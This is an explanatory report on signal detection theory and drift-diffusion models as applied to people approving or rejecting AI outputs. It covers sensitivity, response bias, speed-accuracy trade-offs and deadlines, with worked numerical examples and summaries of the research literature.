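# Speed, accuracy and the tendency to approve: signal detection and drift-diffusion models of approve-or-reject decisions

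## How does signal detection theory describe an approve-or-reject decision?

Many uses of artificial intelligence end with a person approving or rejecting the system's output. For example, a programmer accepts or declines a proposed code change, and a doctor signs a drafted treatment plan or sends it back. Psychologists have two long-established models for such decisions. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell good items from bad ones and their tendency to favour one of the two answers. The drift-diffusion model adds time, treating a decision as a process in which evidence builds up until there is enough to act on. Both models are relevant to the common worry that people who check AI outputs quickly end up approving them by default.

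A reviewer works through a queue of AI outputs, approving or rejecting each one. In signal detection theory, the "signal" is what the reviewer is looking for, which here is a bad output that should be rejected. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Output is bad | Hit | Miss |
| Output is good | False alarm | Correct approval |

Textbooks call the fourth outcome a "correct rejection", because the observer rightly rejects the idea that a signal is present. The reviewer approves the output in that case, so "correct approval" is less confusing.

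The four cells reduce to two independent rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. The base rate, which is the share of all outputs under review that are bad, is a property of the queue and not of the reviewer.

Neither H nor F means much without the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a memory test in which a participant sees 25 faces studied earlier and answers "yes, I saw this one" to all of them. The participant may remember every face, or may remember none and say yes to everything. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects 25 bad outputs out of 25 could be an excellent judge or someone who rejects everything.

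### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that a single number can represent a reviewer's overall impression of how bad an output seems. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps, sees a vague outline, and combines the two into one strength of evidence that a person is approaching. That strength varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same, partly because the fog varies and partly because the nervous system does.

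Outputs vary in a similar way. Sound code may look suspicious because its style is unfamiliar, and a wrong answer may be fluent and tidy. The apparent badness of good outputs therefore forms a bell-shaped distribution, and that of bad outputs forms another, higher on the scale. The distributions overlap, and an output in the overlap could be good or bad, so even a careful reviewer will make some errors.

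The reviewer sets a cutoff on this scale, called the criterion, and rejects whatever falls above it and approves whatever falls below. The hit rate is the proportion of the bad distribution above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of the good distribution above it. The best place for the criterion depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains for people who check AI-assisted work.

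Nobody can observe the two distributions directly, but H and F are enough to reconstruct their positions using z-scores. A z-score gives a position on a bell curve as a number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above or below the mean. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

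Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance of the reviewer's line from the midpoint between the two means:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a reviewer rejects 84% of bad outputs and 16% of good ones. Since 84% of the bad distribution lies above the line, its mean is one standard deviation above the line. Only 16% of the good distribution lies above the line, so its mean is one standard deviation below. The means are therefore two standard deviations apart and the line is halfway between them, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0. A positive c means that the line has moved from halfway towards the bad end of the scale, so the reviewer leans towards approving and an output must look worse to be rejected. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards rejecting.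 When d′ is 0, the reviewer cannot tell good outputs from bad ones and rejects the same share of each.

Two people can differ in accuracy even when their d′ is the same. OECS compares a participant who has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% with another whose rates are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2, but on a test with equal numbers of old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. Their accuracy differs because the second participant says "old" more readily, with a c of −1. A reviewer with the second participant's rates would catch almost every bad output but send back half of the good ones.

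Authors measure c from different points, so published values need to be compared with care. Landy measures it from the mean of the no-signal distribution. With 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 no-signal trials, Landy obtains a d′ of 1.17 and a criterion of 0.385. The same criterion is about −0.20 when measured from the midpoint between the two means, which indicates a slight bias towards reporting a signal.

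### The curve that one sensitivity traces

A reviewer can become stricter or more lenient without becoming better at the task. If d′ stays at 2 while the criterion c changes, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise and fall together. At c = 1, the reviewer rejects 50% of bad outputs and 2.3% of good ones. The reviewer rejects 84% and 16% at c = 0, and 98% and 50% at c = −1.

Plotting these pairs with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis gives a smooth curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the reviewer approves everything, to the top right, where the reviewer rejects everything. Sensitivity determines which curve a reviewer is on, and the criterion determines where on that curve they are. A higher d′ moves the curve towards the top left corner, where a reviewer would reject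 every bad output and no good ones. When d′ is 0, the curve is a straight diagonal line.

Landy shows that the area under the curve equals the probability that the same person, shown one bad and one good output side by side, would pick out the bad one. For a d′ of 2, this probability is about 92%.

The standard version of signal detection theory assumes that the two distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide. Real data often depart from that assumption, according to OECS, and the area under the measured ROC curve is then a safer summary than d′. In some rival theories, called "threshold" theories, the evidence is not graded. The observer either detects the signal or guesses, which predicts a ROC curve made of straight lines instead of an arc. The standard version is a reasonable first approximation for most purposes in the study of review.

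### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose 1,000 outputs arrive and 50 of them are bad, a base rate of 5%. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 1 catches half of the bad outputs, 25 of them, and wrongly rejects 2.3% of the 950 good ones, or about 22. A second reviewer also rejects 4.7% of all outputs, but picks them at random without reading them. This reviewer catches about 2 bad outputs and wrongly rejects about 45 good ones. The table adds two more cases.

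| Reviewer | Bad outputs caught (of 50) | Good outputs rejected (of 950) | Approved | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, c = 1 | 25 | 22 | 95% | 95% |
| Rejects 4.7% at random | 2 | 45 | 95% | 91% |
| d′ = 2, c = 0 | 42 | 151 | 81% | 84% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% |

The skilled reviewer and the random one both approve about 95% of the outputs they see. A flawless reviewer would too, since 95% of the outputs are good. An approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is skilled or negligent. Of the outputs the skilled reviewer approves, 2.6% are bad, compared with 5% for the random reviewer, which is the same share as before review.

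The share of correct decisions is hardly more informative. The skilled reviewer is correct 95% of the time, and so is someone who approves everything without looking. With a neutral criterion, the same skilled reviewer would catch 42 bad outputs instead of 25, but the share of correct decisions would fall to 84%, because good outputs are so common that a modest false-alarm rate produces many errors. Understanding what each reviewer is doing requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and someone has to know which outputs were bad to compute them.

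### From radar to human judgement

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, proposed that noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel heavier or lighter from one lift to the next, so the pattern of a person's mistakes shows how well they can distinguish two weights. Modern signal detection theory came out of work on radar. Acoustics Today (2021) traces it to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors. Spike Tanner applied their ideas to psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, and John Swets and David Green developed them into a general theory of how people detect and discriminate stimuli.

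Signal detection theory is now also used in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and the evaluation of machine-learning classifiers. Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, states that it can be used only when the decision is binary and the answer can be compared with whether the target was really there. The second requirement is hard to meet when the target is an unfair output.

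### Oversight of AI as error detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, which laws and ethical guidelines now call for. They argue that this oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, including both inaccurate outputs, such as a wrong classification, and unfair ones. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect these errors. Response bias, which c measures, is how readily the person reports an error when they perceive some evidence of one. For example, two overseers may notice the same doubtful detail, but only one may report it.

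Langer and colleagues group the influences on sensitivity and response bias by whether they belong to the task, the system or the person. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how influences from different categories can affect different measures. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone and others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The signal was the presence of a theme, so a lower criterion meant saying "present" on weaker evidence. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with working alone, and by 0.34 when an explanation came with them. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. The separation between the two measures is clear enough,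 although each person made only 20 judgements and judging a word puzzle with advice is quite different from approving an AI's finished work.

The direction of such a shift is hard to predict. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five large language models acted as overseers and accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks supposedly behind them. With these accounts, the hit rate (flawed recommendations rejected) stayed above 99%, while the false-alarm rate (sound recommendations rejected) in the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a criterion shift towards rejection, although such accounts might be expected to encourage acceptance. With hit rates so close to 100%, it is hard to tell whether sensitivity changed as well,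 and the behaviour of language models is weak evidence about people.

The effect of oversight also depends on how much the overseer knows relative to the system. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right for 90% of patients, overseen by doctors who are right for 80%, and raises the question of how often they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A rough calculation can assume that each case has only two possible diagnoses and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. A doctor who rejects the tool's answer at every disagreement then has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and shows real skill. But a sensitive overseer can still do harm if the criterion is badly placed. In 1,000 cases, this doctor corrects 80 wrong diagnoses but overturns 180 right ones, so accuracy drops from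 90% to 80%.

Good values of d′ and c do not guarantee that oversight reduces risk. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer also needs the power to change what happens, self-control and suitable intentions. Even a high hit rate does not reduce risk if nobody acts on the reviewer's rejections.

### Why unfair outputs are harder to score

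Inaccurate outputs are straightforward to score in principle, since a patient, for example, either has the disease or does not. To score unfairness, someone must first choose a standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) retells a hiring example used by Langer and colleagues. The provider of a system that selects candidates for interview declares that the selection rate for any minority group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The system then invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's (0.30 against 0.40), so the result is unfair by the provider's rule.

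An overseer at the hiring company may see these figures, still judge the process fair, and approve. That is a miss by the provider's rule but may be a correct approval by the company's standard. The answer could be different again under European non-discrimination law, which, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, has relied less on statistical evidence than on context and judicial intuition. The overseer's perception is the same in each case, and only the label on the output changes. An evaluator who scored many such decisions by the provider's rule could therefore record low sensitivity, or a lean towards approving, in an overseer who sees the figures clearly but disagrees about what they mean.

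Deciding what counts as one output is also difficult. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat group fairness as something to monitor across many decisions, not within single ones. In the hiring example, each of the thirteen rejections might look defensible by itself. The possible error lies in the pattern, which is fragile in small numbers because one more invitation to a woman would have produced exact parity. A reviewer who approves or rejects candidates one at a time never sees the relevant evidence. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* raises a similar concern about physicians who treat patients under time pressure, and suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a system's biases at scale.

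## How does the drift-diffusion model link time spent to accuracy?

Signal detection theory starts from a reviewer's finished impression of an output and leaves out how long that impression took to form. A reviewer who skims a proposed code change for ten seconds and one who studies it for ten minutes each have a d′ and a criterion, but the theory does not relate d′ to the time spent. The drift-diffusion model does, because it predicts both the reviewer's answer and the time taken to reach it.

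Forstmann, Ratcliff and Wagenmakers (2016) point out in *Sequential Sampling Models in Cognitive Neuroscience* that most everyday decisions contain two decisions. People first decide to stop deliberating, and then they choose. Deliberation takes time even when all the information is available from the start. A chess player can see the whole board at a glance but has to work out bit by bit what the position means. A reviewer with a complete document on the screen is in much the same position.

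### Evidence, noise and boundaries

According to Bogacz, Brown and colleagues in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, models of this family all assume that people add up evidence over time, that the evidence fluctuates at random, and that people decide once enough evidence favours one answer over the other. The drift-diffusion model keeps a single running total of the difference between the evidence for the two answers. Evidence that an output is good pushes the total up towards approval, and evidence that it is bad pushes it down towards rejection.

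Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, simulate a version with discrete steps, each of which goes towards the correct answer with a probability of 0.55 and towards the wrong one with a probability of 0.45. They place each boundary ten steps from the start in one set of walks and six steps away in another. Calculating the exact odds for these settings gives 12% errors and an average of 76 steps with the boundaries at ten, and 23% errors and an average of 32 steps with the boundaries at six. The individual steps are equally informative, but random errors have less time to cancel out in the shorter walks. Forstmann and colleagues trace the mathematics to an old gambling problem, in which two players stake one coin at a time until one of them is bankrupt.

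The full model makes the steps tiny and continuous. It has five main ingredients.

| Parameter | Meaning for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Drift rate, v | The average speed at which evidence moves the total towards the correct answer |
| Noise, s | The size of the random fluctuations around that average |
| Boundaries, +A and −A | The totals at which the reviewer approves (+A) or rejects (−A) |
| Starting point | The total before any reading; 0 for a reviewer with no initial lean |
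| Non-decision time | Time that goes on other things, such as opening the output and clicking a button |

Over a short interval dt, the running total x for a good output changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

where dW is a random fluctuation with a mean of zero and a variance of dt. For a bad output the first term is −v dt, so the total drifts down instead of up. The drift rate depends on the output and the reviewer together. It is higher when the fault is obvious, and also when the reviewer is knowledgeable or paying close attention.

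Suppose that v is 0.5 and s is 1, with time in minutes. If we ignore the boundaries, one minute of reading a good output raises the total by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the total is below zero, on the wrong side, about 31% of the time. After four minutes the average and the standard deviation are both 2, and the total is on the wrong side only 16% of the time. Errors become less common with more reading because the average grows in proportion to time, while the spread grows only with its square root.

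Signal detection theory reappears at this point. After four minutes, the totals for good outputs form a bell curve centred on 2, and those for bad outputs form one centred on −2. Both have a standard deviation of 2, so their means are two standard deviations apart. A reviewer who reads every output for exactly four minutes, then approves if the total is positive and rejects if it is negative, has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. In general, a fixed reading time T gives

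d′ = 2v√T / s

so doubling d′ takes four times as long.

### Wald's test and the sense in which the model is optimal

Spending the same time on every output is wasteful, because a reviewer can tell within seconds that some are good or bad. Statisticians faced a similar problem during the Second World War, when they wanted to stop collecting data as soon as they had enough evidence to draw a conclusion. Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed the solution, the sequential probability ratio test.

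The test compares two hypotheses, such as "this output is good" and "this output is bad". After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more likely that observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and multiplies a running product by that ratio. The tester accepts the first hypothesis if the product rises above an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the test becomes a walk between two boundaries. Bogacz and colleagues show that this walk turns into the drift-diffusion model as the observations become smaller and more frequent.

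Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any procedure with the same error rates. The drift-diffusion model has the same property, so it gives the fastest average decision for a given accuracy. In the example, a reviewer who always reads for four minutes is wrong 16% of the time. A reviewer who stops on reaching a boundary, with A set at about 1.67, has the same error rate but takes only 2.3 minutes on average, because clear cases reach a boundary sooner.

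Griffith, Baker and Lepora observe in *The statistics of optimal decision making* that newcomers can find the relation between signal detection theory and Wald's test unclear. In the example, the first reviewer reads for a fixed time and accepts whatever strength of evidence results, while the second keeps reading until the evidence reaches a fixed strength.

Wald's test is the fastest way to reach a given accuracy, but it does not determine how accurate a reviewer should be. A reviewer who uses it with very low boundaries and is wrong 40% of the time is still deciding as fast as possible for that error rate. The best boundary height depends on how harmful errors and delays are, and when outputs vary in difficulty, it may be better to lower the boundaries as time passes.

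### The formulas and a worked example

Wald's test also explains where the model's two main formulas come from. When the running total is x, that total is exp(2vx/s²) times likelier for a good output than for a bad one. At the approval boundary the ratio is exp(2Av/s²). If good and bad outputs are equally common, a reviewer who stops there is right that many times for each time they are wrong. The two boundaries are symmetrical, so the same holds for rejections, and for an unbiased start

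error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Av/s²))

The time formula follows from where the total ends up. It finishes a distance A towards the correct side on most outputs, and the same distance towards the wrong side on the rest. The average finishing distance is therefore A × (1 − 2 × error rate), which is the same as A·tanh(Av/s²). The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. Since the total moves towards the correct side at an average speed of v, dividing the distance by v gives

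mean decision time = (A/v)·tanh(Av/s²)

With v = 0.5 and s = 1, the boundary alone determines how the reviewer performs.

| Boundary, A | Errors | Mean decision time (minutes) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.92 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 3.05 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | 5.43 | 3.3 | 0 |

Extra time reduces the error rate by less and less. Between the first and second rows, the error rate falls by about 16 percentage points per additional minute. It falls by about 7 points per minute between the second and third rows, and by about 3 between the third and fourth.

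The original papers use different notation. Bogacz and colleagues write A for the drift rate, z for the boundary and c for the noise, and their c is unrelated to the criterion. Ratcliff and McKoon place the boundaries at 0 and a, so their a equals 2A in this report's notation. The units of evidence are arbitrary in every version, so multiplying this report's A, v and s by the same number leaves the errors and the times unchanged.

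### A lowered boundary looks like lost sensitivity

The last two columns of the table show the signal detection measures calculated from each error rate. With A at 2, the reviewer rejects 88% of bad outputs and 12% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 2.4. With A at 1, those rates are 73% and 27%, and d′ is only 1.2. The criterion stays at zero because an unbiased reviewer who requires less evidence makes both kinds of error more often, but still at equal rates.

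The two reviewers take in evidence equally well, but the second stops sooner. An evaluator who saw only their hit and false-alarm rates would conclude that the second was worse at telling good outputs from bad. Forstmann and colleagues describe the distance between the boundaries as a measure of caution. Signal detection theory has no separate term for caution, so a loss of caution shows up as a loss of sensitivity.

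Suppose the two reviewers each work through 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad. The cautious one needs about 51 hours, catches 44 of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects 113 good ones. The hasty one needs about 15 hours, catches 37 and wrongly rejects 255. The hasty reviewer therefore approves 71% of the outputs, and the cautious one approves 84%. Lowering the boundary alone reduces approvals here because most of the outputs are good, so most of the extra errors are wrongful rejections. If people who hurry do approve more, something besides the boundary must be the cause, such as a starting point closer to "approve".

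This is easy to miss because the word "threshold" is ambiguous. Researchers who work with the drift-diffusion model generally use it for the boundary, while others use it for the criterion. Ratcliff and McKoon add to the confusion by calling the boundaries "response criteria". A report that a reviewer "lowered their threshold" under pressure could therefore mean either. Suppose the cautious reviewer's false-alarm rate rises from 12% to 27%. If the boundary fell, the hit rate drops from 88% to 73%. If the criterion fell and d′ stayed the same, the hit rate rises to 96%. The reviewer lets more bad outputs through in the first case and hardly any in the second.

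In "race" models, which are related to the drift-diffusion model, evidence for each answer builds up separately, and the first answer to reach its own threshold wins. Lowering both thresholds makes a person less cautious, but lowering only one makes the person favour that answer. A "threshold change" can therefore mean a change in caution, bias or both.

Decision times can help show whether errors come from haste or from a loss of skill. The error rate depends on A multiplied by v, so halving either one raises the errors in the example from 12% to 27%. But a reviewer whose boundary halves takes 0.92 minutes on average, while one whose drift rate halves takes 3.70 minutes. The drift rate might fall because the reviewer is tired or the subject is unfamiliar. The spread of decision times also helps distinguish the two cases. Ratcliff and McKoon report that a lower drift rate typically delays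 the slowest answers about four times as much as the fastest, whereas moving the boundaries changes the slowest times about twice as much as the fastest.

Times from a computer log include non-decision time, so they can understate the percentage change in time spent deciding. If opening the output and submitting an answer take half a minute, halving the boundary cuts the logged time by 60%, but cuts the time spent deciding by 70%.

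### Does the model fit reviews that last minutes?

Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model on judgements that take about a second, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using it only for decisions that average less than 1 to 1.5 seconds and consist of a single stage, which may exclude reasoning tasks. By that standard, a three-minute code review is far outside the model's range.

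Later work has relaxed the time limit somewhat. In *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*, Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025) accept that longer decisions are more likely to involve several processes, but they cite evidence that the standard models can work for decisions of up to about ten seconds. Some of that evidence comes from three experiments by Veronika Lerche and Andreas Voss, using a task that took several seconds per decision. They varied the difficulty, the instructions to be fast or accurate, the physical response and the rewards for each answer. Each change should affect a different model parameter, and the results resembled those from fast tasks.

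Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence*, gave 125 people 18 tasks, some taking about 0.6 seconds and others about 3 seconds. Drift rates across the tasks were related to intelligence. This gives some support to the view that drift measures people's ability to process information, although even the slower tasks were short.

The closest work to real reviewing concerns jobs in which mistakes are dangerous. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, review simulations of air-traffic control, driving and ship surveillance, along with studies of fingerprint and medical images. The models fitted well even when decisions averaged between 2 and 10 seconds. The parameters also moved in sensible directions:

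- When cloud partly hid the ships that people had to classify, evidence built up more slowly.
- Visual noise slowed the build-up for matching fingerprints, and a brief training session reduced the deficit.
- Experts in cell images gathered evidence more efficiently than novices did.
- In every study that increased time pressure, people lowered their boundaries.

A close fit cannot show that people accumulate evidence in one continuous run. Boag and colleagues also cite work in which the standard model fitted tasks averaging up to 7.4 seconds that plainly broke the assumption of a single process. They take this as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare conditions. The models can still fail, and they fitted response times in the ship task very poorly when researchers made the wrong assumption about whether people handled ships one at a time or in parallel. Many of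 these studies used race models, so they support the general idea of accumulation to a boundary more than they support the particular formulas above.

The link between difficulty and delay evidently holds in much slower decisions too. On eBay, buyers and sellers take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones, according to *Response time in negotiation on eBay*. The model predicts this because a borderline offer provides only weak evidence for either answer. In the experimental part, which The Jerusalem Post reported, the researchers made thousands of offers to hundreds of sellers of collectible cards. Sellers rejected the better offers more slowly, and the longer they took to reject a first offer, the more likely they were to accept the second. But few people deliberate over a trading card for hours without a break, and the study gives no reason to think that the model's formulas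 would predict the number of hours.

The same applies to reviews lasting minutes. It is reasonable to use the model to predict the direction of an effect, for example that a reviewer who stops sooner will make more errors of both kinds, but the minutes in the worked example are not forecasts. Three assumptions in particular are less likely to hold for reviews of this length.

The standard model assumes constant drift, meaning that evidence arrives at the same average rate throughout the decision. But a reviewer may learn almost nothing from fifty lines of routine code and then find one line that settles the matter, and a failed test can end the review at once. In these cases the accumulated evidence jumps instead of drifting, and a reviewer who stops just before the decisive line gets little benefit from the time already spent.

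The drift-diffusion model describes a single uninterrupted process in which one stream of evidence leads to one response. A code reviewer, however, may check the purpose of a change, then its logic, then its tests, with a different standard for each, and may answer a message in between. The 2025 guide by Boag and colleagues mentions extended models that allow for several stages, wandering attention or changes of mind. These are more realistic, but some need a lot of computation, and it can be hard to estimate their hidden steps reliably from ordinary data.

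The model treats every moment of reading as a fresh sample, even when the reviewer is rereading. Suppose the reviewer in the example reads an output for two minutes and then reads it again in exactly the same way. The formula for a fixed reading time counts four minutes of evidence and gives a d′ of 2. If the second reading adds nothing new, d′ is still 1.4, the value for two minutes. Whether it adds anything depends on the source of the noise. A second reading can correct a lapse of attention, but it will not help much if the output is wrong in a way that looks right to this reviewer.

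The basic model cannot represent outputs of that last kind, because any positive drift rate leads to near-perfect accuracy if the boundaries are high enough. In 1978, Ratcliff introduced an extended version that lets the drift rate vary from one item to the next. With a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, the evidence favors the wrong answer for 16% of outputs. Reading those outputs for longer makes the reviewer surer of the wrong answer, so the error rate never falls below 16% however long the review lasts.

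Testing any of this on working reviewers would take a lot of data. The 2025 guide suggests about 200 decisions per condition and a minimum of ten errors to fit a standard model. If 5% of outputs are bad and a reviewer misses 12% of those, collecting ten misses would take about 1,700 reviews, or 85 hours at three minutes each. The standard model also assumes that the reviewer's drift rate and boundaries stay constant throughout, but reviewers learn, get tired and become impatient to finish.

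## What does a deadline change in the decision process?

A reviewer under time pressure can save time by lowering the boundary. The drift-diffusion model predicts that this will make decisions faster and increase errors of both kinds. Experiments broadly support this, but people's reactions depend on the kind of time pressure, and hurrying may change more than the boundary.

### Instructions, time limits and quotas

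Someone may simply ask the reviewer to be quick. In an experiment in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, 32 people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. They took 832 milliseconds on average when told to be as accurate as possible, and 650 when told to be as fast as possible. Accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.2%. Such an instruction lets people decide how fast is fast enough, and they can still linger over a hard item.

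A hard time limit applies to each item separately, and a late answer does not count. In *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) gave ten young adults a similar task with a limit of either 0.8 or 1.0 seconds, and paid them for each correct answer that arrived in time. The participants missed only 1.7% of the shorter deadlines and 0.4% of the longer ones. Among answers faster than 0.8 seconds, accuracy was 90% under either limit, compared with 96% in earlier sessions without one. These answers also came sooner, after about 520 milliseconds instead of 602. The limits therefore also affected decisions that would have been fast enough without them.

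A quota sets a number of items to finish in a longer period, such as a shift. Time spent on one item leaves less for the others, but no single item has a time limit, so the reviewer can spend ten minutes on one difficult output and make up the time on easy ones.

The difference between a hard limit and an average matters even when the average time is the same. Suppose the reviewer from the worked example (v = 0.5, s = 1) has two minutes per output. If that is a hard limit, the most accurate strategy is to read every output for the full two minutes and then decide on the evidence, which gives 24% errors. If a quota only requires an average of two minutes, the reviewer can stop early when the evidence is clear and spend the time saved on outputs where it is unclear. A boundary of about 1.54 takes two minutes on average and gives 18% errors.

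### Boundaries that fall as time runs out

The basic model keeps the boundary constant throughout a decision, which makes little sense under a deadline. Suppose a reviewer with a boundary of 2 has a total of 0.6 in favour of approval when time is about to run out. Waiting to reach 2 would mean giving no answer, but approving immediately would be right about 65% of the time if good and bad outputs are equally common. The reviewer should therefore accept weaker evidence as the deadline approaches.

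Modellers represent the effect of a deadline by moving both boundaries towards the starting point as time passes. In simulations by Karşılar and colleagues, earnings were highest when the boundaries nearly met at the deadline. The boundaries had to start moving inwards earlier when the deadline was shorter, or when the simulated person was worse at judging elapsed time. Another approach keeps the boundaries constant and adds an "urgency signal" that grows with time and amplifies the evidence, so that even weak evidence eventually triggers an answer. The two approaches have similar effects on behaviour, and modellers can convert one into the other.

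If the boundary falls over time, slow decisions should be less accurate than quick ones. When the boundary and the drift rate are constant, quick and slow decisions are equally accurate, because they all stop at the same strength of evidence. But if the boundary falls from 2 to 1 over three minutes, the earliest decisions are right 88% of the time and those made at three minutes only 73%.

*Not All Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect* (Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen, 2020) reports three experiments that varied whether instructions emphasised speed or accuracy, and whether there was a response deadline. Instructions and deadlines produced different relationships between speed and accuracy. In the fitted diffusion models, instructions changed the height of the boundary, while deadlines changed how fast it fell. If the same is true of reviewing, a request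 to hurry would make the review of every output less thorough, while a time limit would mostly harm the review of outputs that take a long time to judge.

The results of Karşılar and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this. If their participants had lowered their boundaries optimally, accuracy should have dropped steeply towards 50%, the level of guessing, just before the deadline, but it declined only slightly. The decline was also unrelated to how precisely each person could reproduce a time interval, although people with a poor sense of time should have started lowering their boundaries sooner. A standard model with constant boundaries could explain the data if the drift rate varied from item to item, since slow decisions then tend to be the hard ones. The researchers suggest that people may not have time to adjust the boundary during decisions that last less than a second.

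Longer deadlines give people more opportunity to adjust. Farashahi, Ting and colleagues (2018) used six time limits, from 0.7 to 4.2 seconds, in *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*. Participants saw red and green dots one after another and had to say which colour was more common. A shrinking arc showed the time left. Answering early brought no advantage, because the next trial did not start until the time was up.

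Average accuracy rose from about 62% under the shortest limit to about 78% under the three longest. But under most of the limits, people were less accurate when they answered close to the deadline, even though they had seen more dots by then. Of the six diffusion models the researchers tested, the one that fit the data best combined an urgency signal with "leak", the gradual loss of older evidence. Models with a falling boundary or urgency alone also reproduced the main features of the data. So did a different kind of model, in which the brain jumps at random between states that favour one answer or the other, and jumps more often as the deadline approaches.

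In a second experiment, Farashahi and colleagues replaced the hard limit with stakes that shrank as the person deliberated, so later answers earned less if correct and lost less if wrong. People used a smaller part of the available time, and in five of the six conditions their accuracy no longer fell towards the end. Stakes that shrink gradually seem to affect decisions differently from a cutoff.

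Researchers disagree about whether boundaries also fall when there is no deadline. There is a good theoretical reason why they might. When items vary in difficulty and the reviewer cannot tell in advance which are hard, a long deliberation is a sign of a hard item, and more time may not be worthwhile. Some researchers have found that models with falling boundaries better fit data from tasks without a deadline, while others have found no substantial improvement. The question is hard to settle because falling boundaries and variation in difficulty both make slow answers less accurate. Estimates of how fast the boundaries fall are also unreliable, because a change in the assumed non-decision time can offset a change in the rate of fall.

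The practical benefit of a falling boundary may also be small. In *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*, Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019) calculated that constant and changing boundaries earn similar rewards in most of the changing environments they studied. People without a deadline would then have little reason to lower their boundary over time. A constant boundary is probably a fair approximation for a reviewer with no time limit, but not for one with a deadline.

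### Does hurrying also weaken the evidence?

All of this assumes that a hurried person takes in evidence at the normal rate but decides with less of it. If hurrying also reduces the quality of the evidence, the drift rate falls as well.

Farashahi and colleagues compared trials from neighbouring time limits in which people had taken about the same time to answer. Accuracy was still lower under the tighter limit, and the difference was larger when both limits were short. This seems to show that time pressure damaged people's judgement.

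But the researchers' own simulations show that lowering the boundary can produce the same pattern. Suppose two reviewers have the same drift rate, but one has a boundary of 1 and the other a boundary of 2. Among decisions that took exactly one minute, the first reviewer is right 73% of the time and the second 88%. The second reviewer usually needs longer than a minute, and stops that early only when the evidence happens to be unusually strong. Decisions that took the same time can therefore rest on evidence of different strength.

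Estimates of the drift rate are more direct evidence. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Hare and the Tortoise* that an emphasis on speed can change the evidence itself, whereas the usual view was that people trade accuracy for speed only by changing how much evidence they require. *Vision for the blind* lists their work among six studies in which instructions to be fast lowered the estimated drift rate. It also notes that many other studies fitted their data very well while assuming in advance that speed instructions could not affect drift. Because of that assumption, their good fits are not evidence against such an effect.

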